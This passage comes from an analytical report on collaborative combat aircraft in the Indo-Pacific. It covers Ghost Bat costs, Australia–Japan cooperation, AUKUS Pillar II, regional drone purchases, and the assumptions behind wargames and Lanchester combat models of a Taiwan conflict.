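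Even A$754 million divided by seven, about A$108 million each, overstates the price of each aircraft, because the three-year contract also pays Boeing to develop the new version, support the aircraft and advance the ground infrastructure. Nobody has published a price for the airframe alone. Australia's goal is 10 per cent of the cost of a crewed combat aircraft, which would be about US$8 million if the comparison is with an F-35A. The American CCAs cost three or four times that. Glen Ferguson, who runs the programme at Boeing, told Arthur that the company was "really comfortable" with its affordability, but ten aircraft are too few to test a target that depends on mass production.

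The Australian Department of Defence's *Portfolio Budget Statements* (2026) are a better guide to the spending. They list A$1.32 billion approved for equipment and A$29 million for other inputs, and the total is probably the unrounded figure for the December decision. The project covers ground stations, payloads and support as well as aircraft. The department's ten-year plan (Australian Department of Defence, 2026) includes the Ghost Bat in a much larger category, expeditionary air operations. Before ministers released that plan, The Nightly's *Billions for new Australian military drones to fight wars* reported that it would include up to A$8.1 billion for aviation drones.

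| Stage | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year plan | A$34–41 billion | Expeditionary air operations of all kinds |
| Ten-year plan, as reported before release | Up to A$8.1 billion | Aviation drones, including the Ghost Bat |
| Approved project | A$1.35 billion | Aircraft, ground stations, payloads, support |
| Boeing contract | A$754 million | Seven aircraft, development, support |
| Budget for 2026–27 | A$294 million | One year of the approved project |
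| Spent by June 2026 (estimate) | A$71 million | The approved project so far |

Australia expects to have spent only about 27 per cent of the approved sum by mid-2027, with operational service due the following year. The remaining payments may be due when Boeing delivers, but the schedule leaves little time to fix any problems.

The wider plan also deserves some scepticism. Marcus Hellyer, a former defence official who now follows the budget for a research company, looked for the extra A$14 billion that ministers had promised over four years and found a decrease of A$1.2 billion instead (*Australia's Defence budget 2026-27*, 2026). He attributed part of the difference to the government moving a lot of later money forward into 2025–26 (Australian Defence Magazine, *2026 defence budget released*, 2026). The Ghost Bat is more secure than most of the ten-year plan because it has approval and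 a line in the annual budget.

Arthur attributes Australia's purchase to worry about China's military rise. In their December announcement, the ministers did not name China, but they mentioned 440 jobs, more than 200 Australian suppliers and the 70 per cent of programme spending that stays in the country. Concern about China and the benefits to Australian industry probably both matter, but a press release is poor evidence of which matters more.

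### The arrangement with Japan

On 18 April 2026 the Australian and Japanese defence ministers, Richard Marles and Koizumi Shinjiro, signed an implementing arrangement for joint work on the Ghost Bat. The arrangement ranks below a treaty and fills in the details of a 2025 agreement on sharing defence equipment and services.

Japan's air force will do research on the MQ-28A in Australia during Japan's fiscal year 2026, which ends in March 2027, including education and training in how to run flight tests. According to a defence ministry spokesperson cited in Kadidal's *Japan, Australia to co-operate on MQ-28A to advance JASDF manned-unmanned teaming*, Japan hopes to learn how to operate uncrewed aircraft alongside crewed ones and to find technical and operational problems early. In late April the ministry could not say when the work would start.

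Army Recognition gives more detail but does not name its sources. It reports that the arrangement includes no money, no obligation to buy and no joint development. Japanese personnel can attend mission planning, watch flights and join the analysis afterwards, but they do not control the aircraft. Australia will withhold the autonomy source code, the full mission system design and sensitive details of its electronic warfare equipment. Tokyo classes the visits as training, so Japanese law allows them without a vote in parliament.

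On those terms Japan gains experience but no aircraft. That experience could still be valuable because Japan has yet to choose a CCA. Its air force has to decide how many uncrewed aircraft a pilot can direct, what to show on the pilot's display and how many maintainers a detachment needs. Watching someone else's tests is an inexpensive way to start answering these questions. Knowing how crews use the aircraft would help Japan write requirements for its own, but would be less useful for building one without the source code. Japan is also a possible customer for Boeing, and Ferguson has mentioned it as a potential collaborator.

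Australia and Japan have made a firmer commitment on frigates. Australia is buying its next three from Japan, with the first due in 2029, and has budgeted A$649 million for them in 2026–27 alone.

### Japan's own programmes

Japan is funding several kinds of uncrewed system, most of them far simpler than a CCA. In January 2025 its navy chose the V-BAT, a small surveillance drone from Shield AI that takes off and lands vertically, to fly from its ships. The V-BAT extends a ship's surveillance range but is too slow to accompany a fighter.

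The coastal defence project, called SHIELD, is larger. The draft budget that the cabinet approved in December 2025 gave it about ¥100 billion (US$640 million) for large numbers of aerial, surface and underwater drones, and the government aims to have the system in place by March 2028. The drones would defend Japan's southwestern islands and beaches at short range, so they don't need long runways or fighter pilots to direct them. The project seems to draw more on Ukraine's experience than on the American programme.

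Japan is developing a crewed fighter with Britain and Italy through the Global Combat Air Programme, for service in 2035. The same budget gave the fighter more than ¥160 billion and funded research into drones that would accompany it. In December 2023, Japan and the United States also agreed to jointly research the AI for such drones.

Japan is learning about uncrewed wingmen from Australia, researching their software with the United States and developing the fighter the wingmen would accompany with two European countries. Keeping several partners protects Tokyo if one of them cancels or refuses to share. But the drone's software, the fighter's displays and the data links will eventually have to work together, and nobody has published a common interface for all three efforts.

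### What AUKUS Pillar II has delivered

AUKUS is the 2021 pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. Pillar I concerns nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II covers shared advanced technology. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS advanced capabilities* lists the subjects of Pillar II, which include quantum technology, hypersonics, undersea warfare, autonomy and AI.

In an early trial of autonomy in April 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States flew a mixed group of drones over southern England. They retrained the drones' target-detection software in flight and exchanged AI models, showing that one country's model could run on another's drone. The three governments did not follow the trial with a joint purchase of aircraft.

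Companies found it hard to see the opportunities in Pillar II, according to Defence Technology Review's *AUKUS Pillar II tees off on USVs* (2026). On 30 May 2026 the three AUKUS defence ministers announced the first "signature project", which will develop payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with delivery from 2027. The Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026) lists possible uses including surveillance, strike and the protection of seabed cables. In October Shephard Media's *Five years on* noted that the governments had not said what would follow the project.

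Most other activity in 2026 consisted of trials. The three navies tested underwater surveillance equipment in July during Exercise Lanternfish, according to Naval Today's *AUKUS partners test next-gen underwater surveillance tech* (2026). On 13 September, a British uncrewed submarine, *Excalibur*, launched an inert version of a torpedo on a Scottish test range. The United States and Australia had developed the torpedo together. According to Rafidiarimanda's *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (2026), the launch was meant to prove the connection between the weapon and the vehicle. This is the sort of result a technology pact should produce, but after one test launch the weapon is still a long way from service.

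Singsit (2026), in *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*, described a larger demonstration in October, Maritime Big Play. The partners showed more than 40 technologies at the event, according to UA.News' *Britain to lead development of AUKUS underwater sensors*. Britain led the anti-submarine part with 13 uncrewed boats and four underwater gliders. It also took charge of three payloads for the signature project: a high-resolution sonar, a sensor for finding submarines, and a device meant to affect targets without explosives. All three countries would be able to use the payloads from 2027, officials said in the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats*.

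The same announcement mentioned £3 million, shared among four suppliers, for technology that lets undersea systems cooperate. By comparison, Australia committed A$176 million on its own to 40 Australian-designed Bluebottle uncrewed boats, which will bring its fleet to 55, according to McHerron (2026) in *AUKUS Pillar II developments*. By late 2026, Pillar II had produced tests, one funded project and easier export rules, but no announced combat aircraft.

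### South Korea, Taiwan and India

South Korea, Taiwan and India have committed more money to drones and fighters, but mostly to aircraft that people fly remotely or from the cockpit.

| Buyer | Purchase | Date | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Production of a medium-altitude surveillance drone | December 2023 | About ₩470 billion |
| South Korea | First 20 KF-21 crewed fighters | June 2024 | ₩1.96 trillion (US$1.4 billion) |
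| Taiwan | Four MQ-9B drones | US approval November 2020; contracts 2023–24 | Up to US$600 million approved |
| Taiwan | 291 Altius and 720 Switchblade attack drones | US approval June 2024 | About US$360 million |
| Taiwan | More Altius drones | US approval December 2025 | About US$1.1 billion |
| India | 31 MQ-9B drones | Contract October 2024 | About ₹320 billion (US$3.8 billion) |

The MQ-9B is a longer-range relative of the Reaper. India's deal for 31 averages more than US$120 million per aircraft, but that includes weapons, ground stations and maintenance in India, so the figure is as misleading as the one for the Ghost Bat. Deliveries should begin in 2029. US approvals set the maximum Taiwan may buy, and the resulting contracts can be smaller or come later.

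South Korea is closest to having its own CCA. Korean Air, an airline that also makes military drones, rolled out a stealthy wingman prototype in February 2025. It built the aircraft with the state's defence research agency, and the aircraft is meant to fly with crewed fighters. South Korea has the engineers and an aircraft industry with export ambitions, and its shrinking pool of young men is another reason to want fewer pilots. India's state manufacturer, HAL, is developing a jet wingman called the CATS Warrior and ran the engine of a full-scale model on the ground in January 2025.

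Taiwan's defence ministry, by contrast, set out plans in July 2025 to buy nearly 50,000 small drones from domestic companies by the end of 2027. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory predicts this choice for a weaker state. It also suits Taiwan's geography, because an invasion fleet would come to the island, so its defenders need less range than an American pilot based on Guam.

### How an alliance helps or gets in the way

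Allies matter most because they provide places for aircraft to land. Darwin, on Australia's north coast, is about 4,300 kilometres from Taipei, which is further than a Ghost Bat can fly one way. From Guam, it could reach Taiwan but not return without refuelling. The round trip from Okinawa is under 1,300 kilometres, well within its range. Using Okinawa needs Japan's consent, and a 1960 understanding obliges Washington to consult Tokyo before US forces fly combat missions from Japanese bases. DVIDS's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* (2026) announced from Rota, near Guam, that the aircraft would take part in the US-led exercise. This is practice for operating from dispersed bases, but it doesn't show whether a host government would agree to their use in a war.

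Common software interfaces would let allies share software as well as runways. Australia's budget papers describe plans to explore the market for other companies' mission autonomy and payloads. If the Ghost Bat accepts software written to A-GRA, the American interface standard, all the allies could use an update that one of them pays for. Otherwise, each pairing of software and aircraft needs its own engineering and testing. But the United States can change the standard after allies adopt it.

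Export rules limit how quickly allies can buy and share this technology. US companies normally need a government licence to send military technology abroad, and foreign buyers need permission to pass it on. In 2024 the United States exempted much of its defence trade with Australia and Britain from licensing, but kept a list of excluded technologies, which ministers promised in May 2026 to shorten. The exemption does not cover Japan, South Korea, Taiwan or India. South Korea's KF-21 fighter uses an American-designed engine, so South Korea needs US approval to export it.

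The Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement among exporting states, has also slowed sales of large drones. It was aimed at missiles, but members are also supposed to refuse most transfers of uncrewed aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. In September 2025 the US government said it would review exports of such drones more like those of crewed fighters, which should help any ally that wants to buy an American CCA.

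Allies also need to share data, because two aircraft that cannot exchange sensor readings will search the same patch of sky twice or leave a gap between them. Much of the difficulty is secrecy. Intelligence agencies least want to hand over the recordings of Chinese radars that would improve target-identification software. Japan's limited access to the Ghost Bat is a mild example of such secrecy between friendly governments. A pilot who does not know how the software on an ally's drone identifies targets will find it harder to judge when to rely on it.

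Most of these purchases depend on American suppliers. General Atomics sells the MQ-9B to Taiwan and India, and Boeing owns the Ghost Bat's maker, though most of the work is in Australia. Missile supply matters as much as aircraft supply. The Ghost Bat and both American CCAs have tested the AIM-120, which one US company makes, so in a long war the allies would draw on the same production line. Australia has budgeted A$438 million for air-launched weapons in 2026–27, more than it will spend on the Ghost Bat, and much of that money will go to the United States. Deliveries can also be slow, as with the 66 F-16 fighters that Taiwan ordered in 2019, the first of which it received in March 2025.

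China also supplies parts for allied drones and can withhold them. After Beijing sanctioned the American drone maker Skydio in October 2024 over sales to Taiwan, the company lost its source of batteries and rationed them to one per drone. India cancelled orders for 400 logistics drones early in 2025 because they contained Chinese parts, and Taiwan barred such parts from its large purchase of small drones. In January 2026 China banned the export of goods with both civilian and military uses to Japan's armed forces. Small drones are the most exposed because Chinese firms dominate the production of their motors and batteries. Jets are also exposed because their generators and actuators use rare-earth magnets, and China processes most of the world's rare earths. Excluding Chinese parts makes an aircraft more expensive at first. Allies can share the cost of a replacement factory if they agree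 on which country gets it.

### Added capacity, or added cost and delay

The case for allied capacity rests on contributions other than the number of aircraft, which is small. Ten Ghost Bats would be one for every 15 CCAs the US Air Force wants by the end of the decade. Australia's other contributions include a huge, nearly empty test range, a second design in case the American ones perform poorly, and a factory out of reach of most Chinese missiles. Australia also fired a live missile from its aircraft seven months before the United States did from its own. Japan contributes bases. If several governments might join a war, China has to hold back forces for all of them, even if some would stay out.

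The allies are mostly building separate aircraft. Australia's Ghost Bat, South Korea's wingman, India's Warrior and whatever Japan chooses will each need their own tests, spare parts and software integration, with only small orders to cover the cost. AUKUS Pillar II took almost five years to name its first signature project. UA.News' *Boeing Ghost Bat drops bomb in US for first time* reports that the US Air Force has not selected the Ghost Bat for its programme. However, the US Navy helped test the aircraft in California, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026).

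Alliances can also take money away from drones. Spending on Australia's nuclear submarines rose by about A$2 billion above plan in 2025–26, and Hellyer said much of it was cash for the American and British submarine industries. The increase is larger than the entire approved budget for the Ghost Bat project. The money was brought forward from later years, so the increase did not directly take any aircraft from the air force, and Canberra may be right to value submarines more. But a planner who credits AUKUS with speeding up Australia's work on autonomous systems should also consider that its submarines can reduce the money available for drones.

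The delay argument is strongest for joint development, where partners have to agree on requirements before building anything. It is weaker for simple purchases and weaker still for access to bases, which requires fuel, shelters and permission but no new aircraft. On present evidence, allies contribute more through their location than through the uncrewed aircraft they own. A Japanese order for the Ghost Bat, or an American one under Increment 2, would start to change that, because it would give the Toowoomba factory enough work to show whether the price can fall.

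## Wargames and combat models

Nobody has fought a war with CCAs, so estimates of what they would add come mostly from wargames and combat models. Officials and manufacturers often quote the results but less often mention the assumptions behind them, which can determine which side wins the simulated war.

### How a game reaches a result

In a wargame, people make the decisions. A blue team plays the United States and its allies, a red team plays China, and they take turns moving forces on a map. Military Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* describes a game at CSIS in August 2022 that brought together retired officers and think-tank experts. Each side had a map of the Pacific, and a detailed map of Taiwan was in another room.

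After each move in a wargame, an umpire can work out the losses by using judgement, rolling dice against a table of probabilities, or running a combat model. A combat model is a set of equations that calculates each side's losses from the forces involved. If analysts set all the decisions beforehand and run the model without players, the exercise is called a simulation.

A deterministic model always gives the same result for the same inputs, while a stochastic one includes chance. Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick (2023) told Congress that their Taiwan exercise used deterministic models for combat and a simple stochastic one for economic coercion. According to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, each turn of the CSIS wargame covered three and a half days of war, and the designers based their rules on past battles and estimates of how often each weapon hits.

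When no one has used a weapon in war, its performance figures in a wargame are guesses. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) changed the rules and hit statistics of a commercial tabletop game so that some combat vehicles could operate remotely or on their own. Their experiments can show how such vehicles might fight if the new numbers are right, but not whether any software would achieve those numbers.

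The players are another source of error, since they face no real danger and may know less, or more, than the leaders they represent. So neither a game nor a simulation predicts the outcome of a war. They are better at exposing problems in a plan, such as a base that would run out of fuel on the third day.

### Lanchester's square law

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published a simple combat model in 1914 that still helps to explain why air forces care so much about numbers. Let B and R be the number of blue and red aircraft, and suppose every aircraft can shoot at any enemy aircraft. Each side then loses aircraft at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting:

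dB/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −bB

Here b is the rate at which one blue aircraft destroys red ones, and r is the rate at which one red aircraft destroys blue ones. Multiplying the first equation by bB and the second by rR makes the right-hand sides identical, so bB² − rR² stays constant throughout the battle. A side's strength is therefore the quality of its aircraft times the square of their number, and doubling the number adds as much strength as quadrupling the quality.

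Under Lanchester's square law, if 60 blue fighters meet 120 equally capable red ones, red destroys all 60 and has about 104 left, the square root of 120² − 60². If two uncrewed aircraft of the same capability join each blue fighter, blue has 180 aircraft and wins with about 134 left, the square root of 180² − 120². But if only half of the uncrewed aircraft contribute, blue has 120 and the two sides destroy each other.

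| Share of the 120 uncrewed aircraft that contribute | Effective blue force | Result against 120 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | Red wins, about 104 left |
| A quarter | 90 | Red wins, about 79 left |
| Half | 120 | Draw |
| Three-quarters | 150 | Blue wins, 90 left |
| All | 180 | Blue wins, about 134 left |

Blue has bought the same 180 aircraft in every row, so the result depends on whether the mission autonomy works.

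The outcome also depends on how the autonomy fails. The table assumes that the failed aircraft take no part in the battle, perhaps because they lost contact and went home. Suppose instead that all 120 uncrewed aircraft stay and each shoots half as well as a crewed fighter. If red can't tell the two types apart and spreads its fire evenly, blue wins with about 104 aircraft left, because the uncrewed aircraft draw missiles that might have hit the fighters. If red can identify the crewed fighters and shoots them first, blue still wins, with about 85 uncrewed aircraft left, but loses all 60 crewed fighters.

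No one claims that a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is equal to a fighter, and Lanchester's square law doesn't account for aircraft running out of missiles or damaged forces retreating. The law also assumes that each side's aircraft all arrive together, which is hard when they fly from distant bases. If blue's 180 aircraft arrive as two groups of 90, red destroys the first group and blue wins with about 42 left instead of 134.

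### Invasions and blockades

The best-known public wargame is CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War*, published in January 2023. CSIS simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times, and in most scenarios the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated it. The three lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members, and China also lost heavily.

CSIS set its wargame's invasion of Taiwan in 2026, before any collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) unit existed, so the game couldn't test CCAs. The loss of hundreds of aircraft in the game is a good reason to want some that commanders would be willing to lose, but missiles or better shelters for parked aircraft might reduce the losses more cheaply.

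The game is relevant to the claim that alliances add capability because the only scenario with a clear Chinese victory was the one in which Taiwan fought alone, according to The Debrief. Vermilion China reports that CSIS considered several conditions necessary for a successful defense of Taiwan. Taiwan's army has to hold out, and the United States has to fight directly, because a Chinese blockade would stop the kind of supplies that reach Ukraine. The United States also has to be able to use its bases in Japan and strike the invasion fleet from long range. The need for those bases supports the view that Japan's main contribution is its location.

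A 2022 game by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) was less conclusive. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, led a blue team that included a retired Air Force general and two members of Congress. After three rounds, representing perhaps several weeks of fighting, China had lost many ships and aircraft but neither side had won, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In CNAS-Led Taiwan Wargame, No Air Superiority, No Quick Win*.

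The Pentagon keeps the results of its own games secret, but the Washington Times (2023) reported that, according to analysts and organisers, China often wins them. Military planners learn little from a game the US side wins easily, so they have good reason to set up hard cases. The defeats may reflect that choice and need not contradict CSIS's results.

The kind of war also affects which aircraft are useful. For *Lights Out?* (2025), CSIS ran a wargame 26 times. In it, China tries to cut off Taiwan's shipping instead of invading. According to the report's launch event, Chinese coast guard and militia vessels begin by boarding and seizing merchant ships. At that stage, an aircraft that can watch a convoy for hours would probably be more useful than one loaded with air-to-air missiles.

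Even in an invasion, there is more than one way to use CCAs. *No Dominant Strategy for Air Dominance*, by CSBA, another Washington think tank, compares keeping them near Taiwan for long periods with sending them on hit-and-run attacks elsewhere. CSBA found no single best answer. The two missions need different aircraft, bases and numbers in reserve, so a game that assumes one of them will favour the aircraft that suits it.

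### What the Mitchell Institute's players did with CCAs

The Mitchell Institute, the research arm of the Air & Space Forces Association, has run a series of games about CCAs. In July 2023 it asked operators, engineers and planners from the Air Force and the defence industry to defend Taiwan in a scenario set in 2030. Three blue teams each planned the first two days of a campaign, and a red team responded (Mitchell Institute, 2024).

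*The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024) describes a wargame in which three teams chose from ten hypothetical uncrewed designs, the cheapest priced at $2 million to $15 million. All three teams sent large numbers of uncrewed aircraft ahead of the crewed ones because they expected severe losses against intact Chinese defences.

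One team had to clear Chinese fighters from the area. It opened with 110 small missile-carrying drones and 30 larger ones for jamming and relaying messages. Bombers, fighters and ground crews would launch the small drones, which the team expected to lose. Some would hunt the KJ-500, a Chinese radar aircraft that guides long-range missiles. Others would fly in groups of four to look like crewed fighters and draw fire. In the next wave, 12 stealth fighters flew with 24 uncrewed aircraft that each carried six missiles, the same two-to-one ratio as in the Lanchester example.

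*Wargames Show CCA Could Have Huge Influence in a Pacific War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that participants said the drones made China use up large numbers of missiles. The reasoning is the same as in the case where Chinese forces can't tell drones from crewed fighters. It is plausible, but in a real war Chinese commanders might hold their fire, or their radars might distinguish a small drone from an F-35.

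According to the report, its insights came from the planning teams' choices. The game therefore shows that experienced people, given these aircraft, would use them first and in large numbers. It is much weaker evidence that the plans would succeed.

The aircraft also differ from the ones the Air Force is buying. Many took off without a runway, which the FQ-42 and FQ-44 can't do. The uncrewed fighter in the second wave had a range of about 3,000 nautical miles, which gives it a radius of at most 1,500, roughly twice the published radius of the two real designs. Some of the figures are inconsistent. One diagram gives the first wave 130 uncrewed aircraft, although the listed types add up to 140. The small drones carry two missiles each in the text but three in the diagram, so the total for 110 drones is either 220 or 330.

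The teams also had to decide how much the software could do on its own. In the opening wave, controllers would review a drone's sensor data before clearing it to attack. The team called this supervision "on the loop", though a person who approves each attack is closer to being "in the loop". Players debated when to let the drones attack without that approval, since jamming could cut the link. Gunzinger and colleagues expected autonomy upgrades to be quick and inexpensive because they mostly involve software and computing power. But the Air Force is paying three companies for six months of work just to bring their software close to the standard for a first unit, which suggests otherwise.

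In 2024 the institute ran another exercise on supplying the aircraft. Gunzinger (2025) reports in *Logistics While Under Attack* that teams put their CCAs in southern Japan and the northern Philippines, as close to the Taiwan Strait as they could, despite the greater danger from missiles. Experts from the Air Force's transport command and other offices then estimated the fuel, weapons, airlift and people needed. They judged that hundreds of CCA sorties a day would be feasible if the Air Force designed the aircraft to need little support, for example by having them share the same missiles. Japan and the Philippines would have to agree, so the plan depends on allies even if the United States owns every aircraft.

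Players in the institute's games wanted some CCAs to operate without close control by fighter pilots. Gunzinger argued that using them only as wingmen, with a fighter pilot assigning their tasks, would waste much of their potential.

In a later game, players compared the Air Force's current path with a force that had fewer fighters in total but more bombers, CCAs and radar aircraft, plus the new F-47. All of them preferred the second force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight*. Their preference seems at odds with the 2023 participants' view that CCAs would not reduce the need for modern fighters, though the second force may have saved money by retiring older ones. In June 2026, according to the magazine, experts from the US Air Force, seven allied air forces and industry spent three days testing a possible 2036 American force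 against several crises at once, including a Russian attack on NATO. Games about Taiwan alone tend to leave out the possibility that some aircraft would be in Europe and unable to defend Taiwan.

### Cheap drones and the Hellscape

In a 2020 study by RAND, which does much of its work for the Pentagon, hundreds of networked, low-cost drones guide American anti-ship missiles toward an invasion fleet, according to CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024). A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes 40 minutes to cover 600 kilometres. In that time, a ship moving at 20 knots travels about 25 kilometres, so drones overhead can send the missile the ship's new position. The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* reported that such swarms were also decisive in the Air Force's own games.

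CNAS researchers were more cautious. They combined a dataset of drone sales, studies of three recent wars and a tabletop exercise on drone tactics in a Taiwan war. They concluded that drones alone would not win such a war, and that China was better placed to use them than the United States or Taiwan. China already had a large, varied and fairly cheap fleet nearby, while American drones would need longer range and so cost more. The exercise was meant to generate tactics, so it can't show how often a swarm would succeed.

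In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines would attack the invasion fleet and buy time for other US forces to arrive. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) argues that the idea suits Taiwan better than the United States because drones launched from the island can be small and cheap. It divides the defence into four layers.

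| Layer | Distance from shore | Main weapons | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 80 to 40 km | Long-range attack drones, cruise missiles, uncrewed boats and submarines | Damage ships, use up their defensive missiles |
| Middle | 40 to 5 km | Sea mines, many laid by drones; salvos of 15 to 20 attack drones | Slow and scatter landing craft |
| Final run | Last 5 km | Small drones, guided rockets, short-range missiles | Destroy landing craft within sight |
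| Beach | Shore | Small drones, mines, anti-tank missiles | Stop troops moving inland |

Pettyjohn and Campbell calculate that a raid by 100 attack drones similar to the Shahed and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles could damage about ten ships. The drones alone would hit only two or three. China has more than 140 major warships, excluding transports, so Taiwan would need many such raids. Later raids might do better as the ships ran out of defensive missiles, or worse if China had destroyed Taiwan's launchers. The estimate suggests that cheap drones work best alongside the expensive missiles they are supposed to save. Pettyjohn and Campbell want Taiwan to test and refine the concept.

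Taiwan would also have to build the drones. The same report estimates that it can produce 8,000 to 10,000 small ones a year, while the concept requires tens of thousands.

The Hellscape avoids the problem of jammed communications by requiring less of the software. Weapons in the outer layer would search an area and attack any ship they found, with no one distinguishing warships from decoys. In the terms used for weapons like the Harpy, a human would be out of the loop. The weapons might strike neutral merchant ships, which would be even harder to distinguish from targets because China plans to use civilian vessels as transports.

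China could also use swarms against American bases and ships. CNAS (2025) drew on a US–China wargame and recent fighting in the Middle East to conclude that American forces were unprepared for drone attacks and could suffer significant losses.

### Escalation

Most of these games are about who would win. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, RAND, 2020) instead examines how autonomous systems might affect a crisis in East Asia involving the United States, its allies and China. In its wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems. Wong and colleagues suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because putting people in danger shows commitment.

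The result identifies one way a crisis could escalate out of control. If each side's machines respond within seconds, the first exchange may be over before anyone can ask whether it was a mistake. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes wider concern about such "flash wars". The RAND study used only one scenario, so it can't show how often this would happen. Showing that autonomous systems are more dangerous than crewed ones would require a matching game with only crewed forces. The study's recommendations include playing more scenarios.

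CCAs should pose less of this risk as long as a person decides whether to fire. The risk would grow if commanders adopted the Mitchell players' idea of letting the aircraft hunt for targets on their own when jamming cuts the link. The players also used autonomy settings as signals, which might not work in practice because an opponent can't see a software setting and might learn of it only when an aircraft fires.

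### Interests, jamming and repetition

Critics can point to the interests of the people who run the games. The Air & Space Forces Association campaigns for a stronger Air Force and publishes Air & Space Forces Magazine, so the magazine's favourable coverage isn't independent. The Mitchell Institute's event notice for the launch of the 2023 game's report lists Robert Winkler of Kratos, which makes the XQ-58, and Curtis Wilson of General Atomics among the speakers. Gunzinger thanks a Winkler and a Curtis Wilson, apparently the same men, for leading teams in the 2024 exercise. The players' preference for aircraft that need no runway suits Kratos, whose XQ-58 can take off with rockets, and their advice to buy CCAs in addition to modern fighters suits almost all of the Air Force's suppliers.

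There are reasonable replies. People who build these aircraft know things that other players don't, and the institute has a policy of not promoting particular companies or products. It also publishes many of its assumptions, so outsiders can see that its hypothetical aircraft have longer ranges than the real ones. RAND and CNAS reached the same general conclusion, that numbers matter, with different methods. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because analysts in Washington read each other's work and many have served in the same Pentagon offices.

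The objection about jamming is harder to answer because how well a CCA's radio links would survive near Taiwan depends on secret details of American radios and Chinese jammers, which designers of public games have to guess. Some Mitchell players thought reliable links of about 50 miles (80 kilometres) between aircraft would be enough if one or two in each group carried longer-range equipment. Others thought it too expensive to make every aircraft a link in such a network.

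Designers can run the game with several values and report where the winner changes, as the Lanchester table does for the share of aircraft that contribute. They can also assume severe jamming from the start, as Pettyjohn and Campbell do. Neither approach gives the true value, but the results show the Air Force what to measure. In the simple example above, it would measure whether more than half of the uncrewed aircraft keep fighting.

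Most games are also played too few times to reveal unlikely events. A mishap with a one-in-five chance of happening in each game would be absent from all of three games about half the time. Over 24 games the chance of missing it falls below 1 per cent, but the CSIS runs varied the assumptions and were not true repeats. Analysts can reply that a game can reveal a flaw in a plan without statistics, and that they can use simulations when they want thousands of runs. But simulations lose the human surprise and error that make games useful.

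AI players can make decisions in a wargame and replay it many times. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis and concluded that nobody yet knows why such players escalate. Until someone does, running many games between them would show how the AI players behave, but not whether officials would do the same.

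## The argument that trusted teaming is a strategic requirement

Players in the wargames sent uncrewed aircraft forward because the rules fixed how well the aircraft worked, but a pilot near Taiwan would have to guess. If half the pilots kept their CCAs out of the fight, the result in Lanchester's model would be the same as if half the aircraft had broken down. This is the main reason for claiming that trusted human-machine teaming is a strategic requirement.

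The argument is scattered across several documents. Put together, it has six steps:

1. A war over Taiwan would take more combat aircraft than the United States and its allies can afford to buy as crewed fighters.
2. They also have too few pilots, so most of the extra aircraft must be uncrewed.
3. China would jam radio links, so the aircraft must do much of their work with little supervision.
4. Crews will hold back aircraft they distrust, and will misuse aircraft they trust too much.
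5. The aircraft are therefore worth buying only if crews have calibrated trust, relying on the software where it is reliable and not elsewhere.
6. Nothing else the allies could buy would do the same job, so they need calibrated trust to deter or win.

Officials seldom state the sixth step, but without it the argument shows only that trust is useful.

### Where the steps come from

The fourth and fifth steps come mainly from two American reports from early 2021. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, used the phrase "justified confidence" in its final report. It argued that leaders will not adopt AI systems that often fail or behave unpredictably, and that operators will not use them. *Trusted Partners*, by Margarita Konaev, Tina Huang and Husanjot Chahal of CSET, applied similar reasoning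 to human-machine teams and treated both too much and too little trust as dangers. It also found that only a few per cent of the US military research items it examined on autonomy and AI mentioned trust.

Air Force officials mostly support the other steps. Secretary Meink called mission autonomy "the cornerstone of the CCA concept" in the U.S. Air Force contract announcement, and General Wilsbach spoke of generating mass in contested airspace. Before the Valiant Shield exercise, Pacific Air Forces said that CCAs would fly more sorties with less strain on maintenance and personnel, according to DVIDS. Neither announcement covers how far a crew should rely on the aircraft.

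Allied guidance treats trust as a condition for using AI responsibly. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a technical report that Australia's defence science agency published in 2021, is organised around five questions, including "How can AI be trusted?" It is not formal policy. In June 2025, Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines for research on AI-equipped weapons. They sort projects by risk, require legal and technical reviews of the riskier ones, and rule out fully autonomous lethal weapons.

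The Australian and Japanese texts are about whether a weapon is acceptable, while the Air Force's claim is about whether it is effective. An aircraft could meet one standard but not the other. If a pilot has to approve every manoeuvre, for example, the aircraft may be legally acceptable but useless in combat.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The third step depends on how much a CCA may do when no one can communicate with it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), issued as Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding. This requirement also covers weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes.

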